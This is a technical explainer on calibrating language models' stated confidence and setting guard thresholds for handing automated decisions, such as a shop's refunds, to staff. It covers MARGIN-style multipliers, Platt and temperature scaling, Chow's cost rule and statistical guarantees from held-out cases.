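Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if the model always chooses the same one, right or wrong. For Qwen3.5-9B on new medical topics, the predictions correlated 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. On new kinds of arithmetic problem, which were much closer to the training data, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy.

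How consistently a model gives the same answer is a good guide to its accuracy unless it often repeats the same mistake. On medical questions that Qwen3.5-9B reliably got wrong, its predicted accuracy was often far too high and never fell below the 25% expected from guessing. Similarly, if a shop trains its assistant on last year's refund requests and the assistant then consistently misreads a new refund policy, its confidence will probably stay high.

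### Rating before answering

Prompting can change stated confidence without any training. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, gave models ten questions at a time and asked them to estimate, without answering, how many they could get right. The researchers then asked for the answers in a separate prompt. They tested three models from 2024 on physics, chemistry and biology questions at high-school, college and expert level. The table gives the mean ECE over the nine combinations of subject and level, in percentage points.

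| | Answer and confidence for each question | Answer ten questions, then estimate the number right | Estimate the number right without answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.2 | 17.9 | 13.2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.2 | 38.7 | 13.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 27.0 | 24.7 | 14.5 |

(These means come from the paper's results for each subject. Its own column of averages appears to swap the figures for GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet.)

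The middle column is the fairer comparison because the models there also had to give a count over ten questions. Rating before answering helped all three models, most of all on hard questions. On some easy subjects, it worsened calibration by making the models underconfident. In college biology, where Llama-3-70B was right about 90% of the time, its ECE rose from 1.4 to 17.1 points.

The shop can't use a count out of ten to decide which of ten refunds to hold back. Asking about one question at a time might not help much either, because Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence before solving mathematics problems had an AUROC of 0.500, which is no better than chance. Rating confidence before answering may suit decisions about a whole batch, such as whether to send a new type of request to staff.

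Xu and colleagues also found that models reported higher confidence when told to answer as an expert and lower confidence when told to answer as a layman, though their accuracy was similar. A shop that adds "you are an expert in refund policy" to its prompt may therefore raise the assistant's stated confidence without improving its decisions.

### Comparing an answer with plausible wrong ones

A model that knows little about a subject may give high confidence to any plausible claim. It might report 60% for the claim that an actor was born in 1980 and also 60% for the claim that he was born in 1990. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, use such contradictions to correct the first number. The model writes several alternative answers, called distractors, and rates each one in a separate request. The software then divides the confidence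 in the original answer by the total:

$$f_{\text{new}}=\frac{f_0}{\max\left(1,\;f_0+\sum_j w_j f_j\right)}$$

Here $f_0$ is the confidence in the original answer and $f_j$ the confidence in distractor $j$. The weight $w_j$ comes from a small separate model and is low if the distractor repeats another one or doesn't contradict the original answer. If the shop's assistant gives 0.95 to "a refund is due" and 0.60 to "no refund is due", the corrected confidence is 0.95 / 1.55 = 0.61. If it gives 0.05 to the second claim, the total is 1 and the confidence stays at 0.95. The divisor differs from case to case, so the correction can change the order of the scores, unlike multiplying them all by the same factor.

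The full method, DINCO, averages this corrected confidence with agreement among sampled answers. With five distractors and five samples, it takes about ten times as much compute as a single answer. The researchers tested it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that are difficult for large models.

| | GPT-4.1: ECE | AUROC | Gemini 2.5 Flash: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several guesses in one reply, each with a stated probability | 0.338 | 0.632 | 0.535 | 0.566 |
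| Agreement among ten samples | 0.220 | 0.750 | 0.170 | 0.748 |
| DINCO, text only | 0.161 | 0.605 | 0.079 | 0.697 |
| DINCO with token probabilities | 0.089 | 0.786 | 0.088 | 0.762 |

Both versions of DINCO had a lower ECE than agreement alone. But the text-only version, which uses stated confidence, was worse than agreement at separating right answers from wrong ones in both models. A shop that can't see token probabilities would do better using agreement to decide which refunds to hold back, at about the same cost. DINCO also can't correct a firm misconception. If the assistant is sure of a wrong answer and gives every alternative a confidence near zero, the total stays below 1, so DINCO leaves the assistant's confidence unchanged.

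## How does a clamped calibration multiplier work?

A shop that rents its assistant over the internet can't retrain it, but the shop can record which of the assistant's refund decisions were right and use that record to correct later confidence scores. A calibration multiplier built from that record can remove most of a model's average overconfidence and help software choose between models, but it does little to distinguish one model's right answers from its wrong ones.

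*MARGIN* (Armstrong, 2026) describes a full version of the method. Armstrong designed it for software that asks several models the same question and has to choose one of their answers. It needs only the answers, their stated confidence and, later, whether each answer was right. Armstrong revised the paper in October 2026 and dropped several tests whose scoring records were incomplete, so its results are more modest than those in the May abstract.

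### From a track record to a factor

MARGIN splits the confidence scale into three bands, with boundaries at one third and two thirds, and keeps a separate record for each model in each band. A model's reported confidence may be accurate at 0.5 but far too high at 0.9, and a single factor for the whole scale would not account for this difference.

In each band, the software keeps a moving average of accuracy, $\hat a$, and one of stated confidence, $\bar c$. When it learns whether an answer given with confidence $c$ was right ($z=1$) or wrong ($z=0$), it updates both:

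$$\hat a\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,\hat a+\alpha z,\qquad \bar c\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,\bar c+\alpha c$$

Armstrong sets $\alpha$ to 0.04, so each new outcome gets 4% of the weight. That weight halves after about 17 more answers in the same band, so each band's average mostly reflects its last few dozen answers.

The factor for band $k$ is the ratio of the two averages, $\gamma_k=\hat a_k/\bar c_k$. If the shop's assistant was right on 60% of its decisions in the top band and reported an average confidence of 0.90 for them, the factor is 0.60 / 0.90 = 0.67. A new decision with a confidence of 0.90 then gets a corrected score of 0.60.

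A ratio based on a few answers is unreliable, so MARGIN blends it with the model's overall ratio, $\gamma_{\text{all}}$, which combines all the bands. If the band has $n_k$ outcomes so far, the blended factor is

$$\gamma_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n_k}{n_k+100}\,\gamma_k+\frac{100}{n_k+100}\,\gamma_{\text{all}}$$

Suppose the assistant's middle band has only 25 outcomes and a ratio of 1.10, while its overall ratio is 0.70. The band's own ratio gets a weight of 25/125, or 0.2, so the blended factor is 0.78. Insurers use the same kind of weighting to set premiums for customers with short claims histories.

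The last step multiplies the new confidence by the blended factor and limits the result to the range from 0 to 1:

$$\tilde c=\min(1,\;\gamma_{\text{eff}}\,c)$$

When several models answer the same question, the software adds up the corrected scores for each distinct answer and picks the answer with the highest total.

Using one confidence band instead of three made little difference in Armstrong's tests with changing workloads, where expected calibration error (ECE) changed by less than 0.01. One likely reason is that models report high confidence on most answers, so nearly all of them fall in the top band.

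### How quickly the factor changes

Both averages start at the midpoint of their band, so the factor starts at 1 and the first scores pass through unchanged. The top band's midpoint is 0.833. If the assistant reports 0.95 on its first decision and is wrong, the accuracy average falls to 0.800 and the confidence average rises to 0.838. The factor is then 0.955, which lowers the next reported 0.95 to 0.91. A shop with a threshold of 0.90 would still issue a refund at that score without review. A second error in a row would lower the next 0.95 to 0.87.

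If an assistant always reports 0.90 and is right 60% of the time, its corrected score will be about 0.70 after 25 outcomes, 0.64 after 50 and 0.60 after 100. A developer who finds this too slow could, for example, hold a new assistant's scores down until it has completed 20 tasks.

The estimate never settles completely, because the software keeps forgetting old outcomes. If the true accuracy is 0.60, the moving average varies around it with a standard deviation of

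$$\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}\times 0.6\times 0.4}\approx 0.07$$

A confidence of 0.90 could therefore become 0.53 one week and 0.67 another, even though the assistant hasn't changed. A smaller $\alpha$ would make the scores steadier but slower to reflect a real change.

### A limit on the factor

MARGIN puts a clamp on the corrected score only. A developer might also clamp the factor, so that a short run of bad luck can't move the scores very far. With a lower limit $L$ and an upper limit $U$, the factor becomes

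$$\gamma'=\min\bigl(U,\max(L,\gamma)\bigr)$$

If the shop sets $L$ to 0.85, the assistant's factor of 0.67 rises to 0.85, and a confidence of 0.90 becomes 0.77 instead of 0.60. The clamp blocks more than half of the correction the assistant needs. More data won't help, because the floor is the same after 10,000 refunds as after ten. Blending protects better against small samples because its influence fades as the record grows.

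The harm from the floor depends on how overconfident the model is. The table applies the floor to four earlier results from the literature, with each factor calculated from the model's mean confidence and accuracy.

| | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Factor needed | Mean confidence with a floor of 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, financial documents | 98.5% | 82.9% | 0.84 | 84% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, software patches | 73% | 35% | 0.48 | 62% |
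| Gemini 3 Pro, software patches | 77% | 22% | 0.29 | 65% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, open conjectures | 61.7% | 10.3% | 0.17 | 52% |

The floor would hardly matter for the financial questions. For the software patches and the conjectures, it would leave the models almost as overconfident as before.

Limits of this kind are hard to find in public documentation. *Calibration Specification*, an anonymous document for a sports-prediction system, adds or subtracts a total correction of at most 0.15 instead of multiplying, so a forecast of 0.90 could fall no lower than 0.75. *Fast Feedback Loops*, a draft specification for autonomous trading agents, corrects stated confidence without any such limit, though it restricts a different factor, which ranks stored notes for retrieval, to between 0.5 and 1.5. A short web search found no controlled test of limits on a calibration factor, and therefore no experimental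 support for choosing 0.85 or any other value.

### Scores that reach certainty

Factors above 1 cause a different problem. Suppose the assistant is underconfident, with an accuracy of 0.95 and a mean confidence of 0.80. Its factor is 1.19, which raises every confidence above 0.84 to more than 1, and the clamp then reduces it to exactly 1. Answers given at 0.85 and 0.99 both get a score of 1, so the software can no longer rank them, and no threshold can hold either back.

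The logarithmic score from the previous section, also called log loss, shows why certainty is such a risky report. For an answer with confidence $c$, the penalty is

$$\mathrm{loss}=\begin{cases}-\ln c & \text{if the answer is right}\\ -\ln(1-c) & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

A wrong answer with a confidence of 1 has an infinite loss, which no number of right answers can offset. But the Brier score has a maximum penalty of 1.

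A ceiling of 0.99 on the corrected score limits the loss on a wrong answer to 4.6 and adds only 0.01 to the loss on each right one. Raising the ceiling to 0.999 would reduce the average loss only if fewer than about one in 250 of the answers at the ceiling were wrong. MARGIN's record is too short to show that the error rate is that low. With $\alpha$ at 0.04, its moving average carries about as much information as a plain average of 49 answers, and a model that is wrong 6% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting 49 in a row right.

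The shop could instead forbid factors above 1, so that the correction never raises confidence. It would still need a ceiling on the score, because some models report 100% confidence even before the correction.

### Learning faster from mistakes

Armstrong proves that lowering the accuracy estimate faster after a mistake than raising it after a success biases the estimate. A cautious developer might choose these unequal rates because reputation systems often use them to deter people who build up trust and then abuse it. Armstrong argues that language models don't adjust their confidence to exploit a record in this way.

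Let $\theta$ be the model's true accuracy and $\mu$ the value around which the estimate settles. A right answer raises the estimate by $\alpha_{\text{up}}(1-\mu)$ on average, and a wrong one lowers it by $\alpha_{\text{down}}\,\mu$. The estimate stops drifting when the two effects balance:

$$\theta\,\alpha_{\text{up}}(1-\mu)=(1-\theta)\,\alpha_{\text{down}}\,\mu \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mu=\frac{\alpha_{\text{up}}\,\theta}{\alpha_{\text{up}}\,\theta+\alpha_{\text{down}}(1-\theta)}$$

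If the model is right 80% of the time and the software learns twice as fast from failures as from successes, $\mu$ is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or 0.67. A model that always reports 0.80 is already perfectly calibrated, but the correction would reduce its confidence to 0.67. Learning twice as fast from successes would make the same model look 89% accurate. The estimate matches the true accuracy only when the two rates are equal, or when the model is always right or always wrong.

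The theorem assumes that accuracy stays fixed and outcomes are independent, so it doesn't show that equal rates are best when the work changes. In one of Armstrong's tests, the problems suddenly became much harder. Learning four times faster from failures gave an ECE of 0.168, against 0.131 with equal rates, but the difference was too uncertain to tell which was better. Learning four times faster from successes was clearly worse, at 0.397. A shop that is more concerned about wrong refunds than unnecessary reviews doesn't need unequal rates, because it can raise its threshold and leave the estimate unbiased.

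### One factor keeps one model's answers in order

Multiplying scores by the same positive factor keeps them in the same order, so a single factor can't improve the ranking of a model's answers within a band. The clamp can make the ranking worse by creating ties at 1.

Assistant B reported confidence of 0.9 on its seven correct refund decisions and 0.8 on its three wrong ones. Both values fall in MARGIN's top band. Accuracy is 0.70 and mean confidence is 0.87, so once the record has settled, the factor is about 0.80. This lowers confidence to 0.72 on the correct decisions and 0.64 on the wrong ones. Average confidence now equals accuracy, and the Brier score improves from 0.199 to 0.178. But ECE rises from 0.31 to 0.39, because confidence on the seven correct decisions has moved further from 1.

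The multiplier can reverse the ranking of two answers in different confidence bands. If the factor is 0.67 in the top band and 1.00 in the middle band, a confidence of 0.70 drops to 0.47 while 0.65 stays the same. The ranking of answers from different weeks can also reverse because the factor changes over time, which has nothing to do with the merits of either answer.

The same limit applies when software samples several answers from one model and weights each vote by its confidence. If all the answers are in the same band, the multiplier scales their weights equally and the winner doesn't change. Training the model differently can change the winner. *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, an MIT EECS article about the Brier-penalty training that Damani and colleagues developed, reports that weighting votes by the trained model's confidence improved both accuracy and calibration.

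### Tests on coding problems

Armstrong tested MARGIN on programs that 18 open models wrote for three sets of Python problems. HumanEval and MBPP contain fairly basic problems, while the hard subset of BigCodeBench requires longer programs that use outside libraries. Nine models ran on cloud services and nine locally in compressed form. Each model output a confidence from 0 to 100 with each program, and automated tests checked whether the program was correct.

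MARGIN began each set with no record. For each problem, it corrected all the models' scores before it received the results showing which programs had passed. Armstrong repeated this with the problems in 100 different random orders.

| | ECE: raw | ECE: corrected | Right program ranked above wrong one: raw | Corrected | Chosen program right: raw | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (164 problems) | 0.128 | 0.020 | 46.5% | 81.7% | 94.5% | 95.3% |
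| MBPP (257) | 0.175 | 0.019 | 49.9% | 81.3% | 87.9% | 92.3% |
| BigCodeBench (144) | 0.727 | 0.130 | 42.4% | 63.4% | 13.9% | 27.9% |

The ranking columns are based on pairs of models that attempted the same problem, where one model's program was right and the other's was wrong. They give the percentage of pairs in which the right program had the higher confidence. Ties count as half, so 50% is chance.

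The large drop in ECE is convincing, but the corrected values are probably lower than a user of any one model would see. Armstrong pooled the 18 models and averaged across the 100 random orders before measuring the gaps between confidence and accuracy, so overconfidence in one model can cancel underconfidence in another.

A factor keeps a single model's answers in order, but the ranking gains come from pairs that compare two models, each with its own factor. If a weak model and a strong one both report 0.95, the weak model's lower factor places it below the strong one. Much of the gain could therefore come from learning which models are better. Armstrong compares the rankings with those based on raw confidence, but not with a ranking based on past accuracy alone, so it isn't clear how much the stated confidence contributed.

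Ties also affect the last two columns. Two programs count as the same answer only if their text matches almost exactly, and raw confidence left the top answers tied on 60% to 79% of the problems. Armstrong's software broke ties by a fixed order of model names, which happened to work well on HumanEval. If it had broken them at random, raw confidence would have scored 86.2% there instead of 94.5%, and MARGIN would have scored 95.0%. MARGIN's improvement over raw confidence would then be clear on all three sets, at 9 to 13 percentage points. With the fixed order, the difference on HumanEval is too small to be conclusive.

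Even a clear improvement over raw confidence doesn't show that using 18 models is worthwhile. The May abstract claimed that MARGIN's choices beat the best single model on three of four benchmarks. The October version drops this claim and says the gains don't establish an advantage over using the strongest model when it is known, which would also cost less to run. In these experiments, MARGIN also received the test result for every model's program. A service that checks only the answer it used wouldn't have all of those results.

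### When less accurate models are more confident

On BigCodeBench, models with higher average confidence tended to have lower pass rates, with a correlation of −0.69 across the 18 models. Armstrong calls this confidence inversion. It also appeared in the comparison of individual programs, where the more confident model was right in only 42.4% of pairs (95% interval 39.0% to 45.6%), so trusting the more confident of two models would have been less accurate than choosing between them at random.

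The evidence is weaker for the nine cloud models alone. Their average confidence still fell as pass rates rose, with a correlation of −0.57, but the interval for the pairwise comparison ran from 40.1% to 51.4%, which includes chance. The local models are compressed, and some ran with limits on how much text they could process. Armstrong can't rule out that some programs were cut short, so the experiment doesn't show why the inversion occurred.

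Some models often gave no usable confidence. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B gave a usable confidence for only 55 of its 164 HumanEval programs, and MiniMax-M2.5 for 93 of its 141 BigCodeBench programs. These gaps could affect the comparison if models omit their confidence more often on certain kinds of problems.

A separate factor for each model can correct an inversion between models, because overconfident models get lower factors. If a single model is wrong more often when it reports 0.95 than when it reports 0.85, the multiplier can't correct this, because both values are in the same band.

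### Simpler corrections that did better

Armstrong also ran five simpler methods on the same outcomes, and four of them had a lower ECE than MARGIN on BigCodeBench. The values below follow from the differences Armstrong reports.

| | Corrected score | ECE on BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| One factor per model | Confidence × accuracy ÷ mean confidence, over the last 200 answers | 0.04 |
| Past accuracy | The model's accuracy over the last 200 answers, ignoring its new confidence | 0.04 |
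| Histogram | Success rate at similar confidence, within the last 200 answers | 0.05 |
| Online Platt scaling | S-shaped curve, adjusted after each outcome | 0.09 |
| MARGIN | Confidence × blended factor for the band | 0.13 |
| Decayed histogram | Success rate at similar confidence, with older outcomes fading | 0.14 |

The first row is the simplest form of the same multiplier, without bands, blending or fading memory. It had less than a third of MARGIN's calibration error. The result also held when Armstrong used only the cloud models. On HumanEval and MBPP, MARGIN beat the decayed histogram, but its comparisons with the other four were inconclusive.

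MARGIN's starting values could explain most of its disadvantage. Suppose a model reports 0.90 on 141 problems and gets 20% right. MARGIN's accuracy estimate starts at 0.833 and falls gradually, so its corrected scores average about 12 points too high over the whole run, close to the measured ECE of 0.13. A plain average has no starting value to correct, and with fewer than 200 problems it uses every outcome so far. Armstrong did not test this explanation.

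The method in the second row ignores the new stated confidence and gives every answer from a model nearly the same score, yet it had one of the lowest calibration errors. Like the assistant that always reports its own average accuracy, it shows that a low ECE is a poor reason to choose a correction whose scores will be compared with a threshold. The ranking changes when models start with a track record from easier problems, because MARGIN's shorter memory is then an advantage.

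### Curves and histograms

A multiplier assumes that accuracy is proportional to confidence within each band. Other corrections make different assumptions. The S-shaped curve of Platt scaling, which the computer scientist John Platt developed for an older kind of classifier, has two fitted numbers:

$$\tilde c=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(ac+b)}}$$

Developers normally choose $a$ and $b$ to minimize log loss on past answers. The curve never reaches exactly 0 or 1, so unlike a multiplier, it can't produce certainty. Platt also recommended softening the outcomes used for fitting. With 28 right answers and 12 wrong ones, the targets are 0.967 and 0.071 instead of 1 and 0, which stops a small sample from forcing the curve to extremes. If $a$ is negative, the curve reverses the order of all the scores, so Platt scaling can correct the scores of a model whose confidence is consistently higher for wrong answers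 than for right ones.

The online version in Armstrong's tests starts with $a=1$ and $b=0$, so it turns a confidence of 0.90 into 0.71 before it has any outcome data. This helped early on with BigCodeBench, where the models were badly overconfident, but it would make a good model look too uncertain at first.

Temperature scaling uses a single number, $T$. In its original form, it divides the raw scores that a model gives to its possible answers by $T$ before converting them to probabilities. The highest-scoring answer stays the same, so accuracy does too. The documentation of Ludwig, a machine-learning toolkit, says that the method almost always improves calibration without hurting accuracy and recommends it as a default for classifiers. Software that has only a stated confidence can apply the same idea to its log-odds:

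$$\ln\frac{\tilde c}{1-\tilde c}=\frac{1}{T}\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Temperature scaling with $T=5.4$ lowers a confidence of 0.90 to 0.60, but no positive value of $T$ can move a score across 0.50. If the assistant is right only 20% of the time when it reports 0.90, temperature scaling can lower the score only to just above 0.50. Multiplying the score by 0.22 lowers it to about 0.20, which matches the assistant's accuracy.

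A histogram makes the fewest assumptions. It sorts past answers by confidence, usually into ten bins, and replaces each new score with the success rate in its bin. With enough data, it could learn the relabelling that Assistant B needs. It can also reverse the order of two bins if past answers in the lower-confidence bin succeeded more often. Every answer in a bin gets the same score, so any useful differences between them are lost.

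The table compares these methods for an assistant that has been right 60% of the time when it reported 0.90.

| | 0.80 becomes | 0.90 becomes | 0.95 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| The same, with a floor of 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Temperature of 5.4 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Histogram with ten bins | Success rate in its own bin | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Small samples are a particular problem for histograms because each bin needs its own record. The decayed histogram in Armstrong's tests sets a bin's estimate to its first outcome, either 0 or 1, and then moves it 2% of the way toward each new outcome. The first outcome still has half the weight after 34 more answers in the bin.

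*Fast Feedback Loops* uses isotonic regression, which fits the record with steps that never fall as confidence rises. The specification starts using it after 30 outcomes. It notes that the correction becomes a constant if the model always reports 90%, and proposes telling the model to use the full scale.

### Pushing probabilities outward

Some forecasting systems have to correct the opposite fault, probabilities that stay too close to 50%. *Calibration Specification* calls this compression and allows the largest single correction for it, up to 0.15.

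Averaging is one reason a combined forecast can be too close to 0.5. Suppose two forecasters start from even odds, and each finds independent evidence that raises the probability of an event to 0.70. The average of their forecasts is also 0.70. But combining the evidence means multiplying the two odds of 7 to 3, which gives 49 to 9, a probability of 0.84. Temperature scaling with $T=0.5$ gives the same result because it squares the odds. It also moves a forecast of 0.30 away from 0.5, to 0.16.

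Multiplying by a single factor can't push forecasts away from 0.5 in both directions, because a factor above 1 raises 0.70 and 0.30 together. Even a curve that can, such as squaring the odds, helps only if the forecasts being averaged draw on separate evidence. Ten answers sampled from one model rely on much the same knowledge, so squaring the odds of their average could make a reasonable forecast overconfident.

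### Using more than the stated number

Corrections also help less when a model's errors are inconsistent. Vyborov, in *agents that improve without retraining*, split the errors of seven forecasting agents into bias, which pushes forecasts in a consistent direction, and noise, which makes an agent give different answers to equivalent problems. Bias made up at most 6.5% of the error in any agent, so Vyborov concludes that recalibration targets the smaller part of the problem.

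The figures are self-published, and the conclusion depends on how the split treats overconfidence. If a forecaster gives 0.90 when the chance is 0.70 and 0.10 when it is 0.30, its errors cancel on average, so a measure of average bias would miss them, although temperature scaling could correct both. Even so, no calibration curve can separate two answers with the same stated confidence.

Doing so requires other information about the answer. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) argues that temperature scaling suits single predictions but is a poor fit for agents that work over many steps. Its method collects confidence signals throughout an agent's run, summarizes how they develop, and trains a small separate model to estimate the chance of success from the summary. A general version had the lowest ECE of the methods tested on GAIA, a set of AI assistant tasks outside its training data.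 Two runs that end with the same stated confidence can get different estimates if one went less smoothly. The shop would need recorded runs with known outcomes to train the model, and the provider would have to expose the signals the model uses.

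## Where should a guard threshold be set?

A guard threshold should depend on how bad a wrong answer is compared with handing the case to a person. It is simple to calculate as a true probability that an answer is right, but stated confidence is often higher than that probability. Developers therefore have to check past cases to find which stated confidence corresponds to the accuracy they need. Statistical methods can provide a guarantee for the result if new cases resemble the old ones.

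### The cost rule

Suppose a right answer gains $b$, a wrong one loses $\ell$, and handing the case over counts as zero. If an answer is right with probability $p$, acting on it is worth $pb-(1-p)\ell$ on average. This is more than zero when

$$p>\frac{\ell}{b+\ell}$$

If $b$ is 1 and $\ell$ is 9, the threshold is 0.90. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 0.50.

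For the online shop, suppose a staff review costs $4 and an undeserved refund costs $40. Compared with a review, a correct automatic refund saves $4 and a wrong one loses $36, so the threshold is 36/40, or 0.90. More simply, the threshold is one minus the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. C. K. Chow published the rule in this form in 1970.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule requires knowing only whether the probability is above the threshold, not its exact value. If the threshold is 0.80, the shop treats refunds with probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 the same. Calibration errors therefore matter only when they move an answer across the threshold.

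*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of the rule that also lets the costs differ from case to case. With a $4 review, the threshold for approving a refund is 0.99 for a $400 coffee machine but only 0.60 for a $10 mug. If wrongly refusing a refund loses the shop $80 in future sales, the assistant should need a confidence of 0.95 to refuse one without review.

These figures hold only if reviewers are always right. If reviewers get 5% of the $40 cases wrong, each review costs $4 plus an average of $2 in errors, and the threshold drops from 0.90 to 0.85.

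### What overconfidence costs

Suppose the assistant reports a confidence above 0.90 on 1,000 decisions, but only 75% of them are right. If a right answer gains 1 and a wrong one loses 9, the total is 750 − 2,250 = −1,500. Handing all 1,000 to a person would have scored zero, so automating with this guard is worse than not automating. At the shop, where each unit is worth $4, the loss is $6,000.

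The threshold of 0.90 was correct for these costs, but the shop applied it to a number that wasn't the probability of being right. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites earlier work by Fumera and colleagues showing that the rule performs poorly when the probability estimates are far off.

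The shop can avoid this by choosing the threshold from its own records. Suppose it has checked 1,000 past decisions, in which the assistant reported only four different confidence values.

| Stated confidence | Decisions | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 300 | 294 | 98% |
| 0.95 | 300 | 279 | 93% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 170 | 85% |
| 0.80 | 200 | 120 | 60% |

The next table shows what would have happened with each possible threshold.

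| Lowest confidence let through | Refund decisions automated | Errors among them | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 300 | 6 (2.0%) | 240 |
| 0.95 | 600 | 27 (4.5%) | 330 |
| 0.90 | 800 | 57 (7.1%) | 230 |
| 0.80 | 1,000 | 137 (13.7%) | −370 |

The best threshold is 0.95. A threshold of 0.90 lets through the 200 decisions at exactly 0.90, which are right only 85% of the time and lose 100 units in total. About 93% of all the automated decisions at that threshold are still right, which seems to satisfy the cost rule, so a developer should check accuracy just above the threshold as well as the average for everything that passes.

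Raising a threshold brings diminishing returns, as *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains in its account of Chow's work. Sending the 200 least confident decisions to staff avoids 80 errors, or 0.40 per review. The next 200 reviews avoid 0.15 errors each, and the 300 after that avoid 0.07 each. A review costs a tenth as much as an error, so the shop should stop when another review would avoid fewer than 0.10 errors. This again gives a threshold of 0.95.

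### Putting the threshold in the prompt

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose using the same rule to grade language models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model gains by guessing. Nine of the ten popular tests they reviewed are graded this way. They suggest stating a confidence target $t$ in the instructions and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for each mistake. A model then gains from answering only when its chance of being right is above $t$. With a target of 0.90, the penalty is nine points, as in the shop's example. (They give a penalty of 2 for a target of 0.75, but their formula gives 3.)

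The model itself has to apply this threshold, and GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B did so unreliably. Wu and colleagues tried to train a model to follow such targets, but it gave wrong answers about equally often whatever the target was.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces that failure to the training algorithm, which samples several answers to a question, compares their rewards, and divides the differences by their standard deviation. Suppose six of eight answers are right and two are wrong. A wrong answer loses one point with a target of 0.50 and nine points with a target of 0.90. After the division, a wrong answer gets a training signal of −1.73 in both cases, so the larger penalty has no effect. Without the division, the signals are −1.5 and −7.5.

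He and colleagues removed the division. They also scaled down all the rewards for high targets as training went on, because very large penalties made it unstable. Scaling the rewards for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions by the same factor doesn't change which choice is best.

When the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the resulting model, based on Qwen3-4B, raised its abstention rate across eight sets of questions from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still about nine points below the 0.9 target.

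Most of the shortfall came from factual questions that the model could rarely answer. On SimpleQA Verified, it answered fewer than 5% of questions correctly when it had to answer all of them. With targets from 0 to 0.9, its accuracy on the questions it chose to answer fell short of the target by an average of 38 points. A larger model, with 30 billion parameters, fell short by 37 points on the same benchmark.

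The researchers also compared their prompted target with a method in which outside software applied a threshold to the stated confidence of a model trained with Damani and colleagues' Brier penalty. They scored both methods on accuracy and the number of questions answered. Averaged over the eight sets, the outside threshold did better with the small model (0.173 against 0.153), and the prompted target did better with the larger one (0.188 against 0.146).

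Small changes to the outside threshold would often make no difference, because the Brier-trained model reported confidence only in steps of 0.1, although its prompt allowed more decimals. Thresholds of 0.81 and 0.90, for example, would let through exactly the same answers. A shop should check which values its assistant reports before choosing between thresholds such as 0.88 and 0.90.

### Guarantees from held-out cases

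A threshold chosen because it did best on past cases will often do worse on new ones, since part of its success was luck. The shop can test for this on held-out cases, which it did not use to choose the threshold.

Suppose the 1,000 decisions in the table are held-out cases, and the shop wants to be 95% sure that at most 5% of its automated decisions are wrong. At a threshold of 0.99, six of 300 automated decisions were wrong, so the upper limit on the true error rate is about 4%. At 0.95, 27 of 600 were wrong. That is 4.5%, but the upper limit is about 6%, so only the 0.99 threshold meets the shop's requirement. Strict error limits require a lot of data. Even with no errors, it takes 149 held-out decisions to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 2%.

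Testing many thresholds also creates a risk that an unsafe one will pass by luck. Learn-Then-Test, a method by Angelopoulos and colleagues, corrects for this. It assumes every threshold is unsafe and accepts only those for which the data rule that out, allowing for the number of tests. One way to do this is to test the strictest threshold first, work downward and stop at the first failure.

*Controlling Uncertainty and Hallucination Risk in Multi-Agent Fact Verification* (Kostka and Chudziak, 2026) applies Learn-Then-Test to a group of AI agents that check facts. The software lowers a claim's score when the agents disagree, then finds a threshold that limits the expected share of errors among accepted claims. With a 2% limit, the method accepted 71.7% of the claims it should have accepted (its recall), compared with 47.4% for simpler scores.

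The statistical test can enforce the 2% limit even with a poor confidence signal, but the comparison shows that the system then has to hold back many more good answers than it would with a better one.

All these guarantees assume that future cases come from the same source as the held-out ones. If the shop changes its refund policy or the provider updates the model, the old test no longer supports the threshold. Even rewording the confidence question can change which answers pass the threshold. The guarantees also apply to the average error rate over many cases, so the rate could be much higher for a rare type of request.

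### Acting only on a lower bound

*Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a more cautious approach. The system estimates how often similar past answers were right, subtracts a margin for error, and acts only if the result is still high enough.

In their experiments, three models debated multiple-choice questions for up to four rounds. After each round, the software averaged the probabilities that the models gave to each option. It summarized the debate by two numbers, the probability of the leading option and its margin over the runner-up. It then looked up the $k$ past debates with the closest numbers, using $k$ = 128, 256 and 512, and calculated

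$$\text{lower bound}=\max_k\left[\hat q_k-d_k-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(12/0.03)}{2k}}\right]$$

Here $\hat q_k$ is the share of those past debates in which the leading answer was right, and $d_k$ is an allowance for differences between the past debates and the new one. The last term allows for chance. The 12 is four rounds times three values of $k$, and 0.03 is the accepted probability that any of the bounds is too high. If the lower bound reaches the threshold, the system acts. Otherwise the debate continues, and after the fourth round the case goes to a person.

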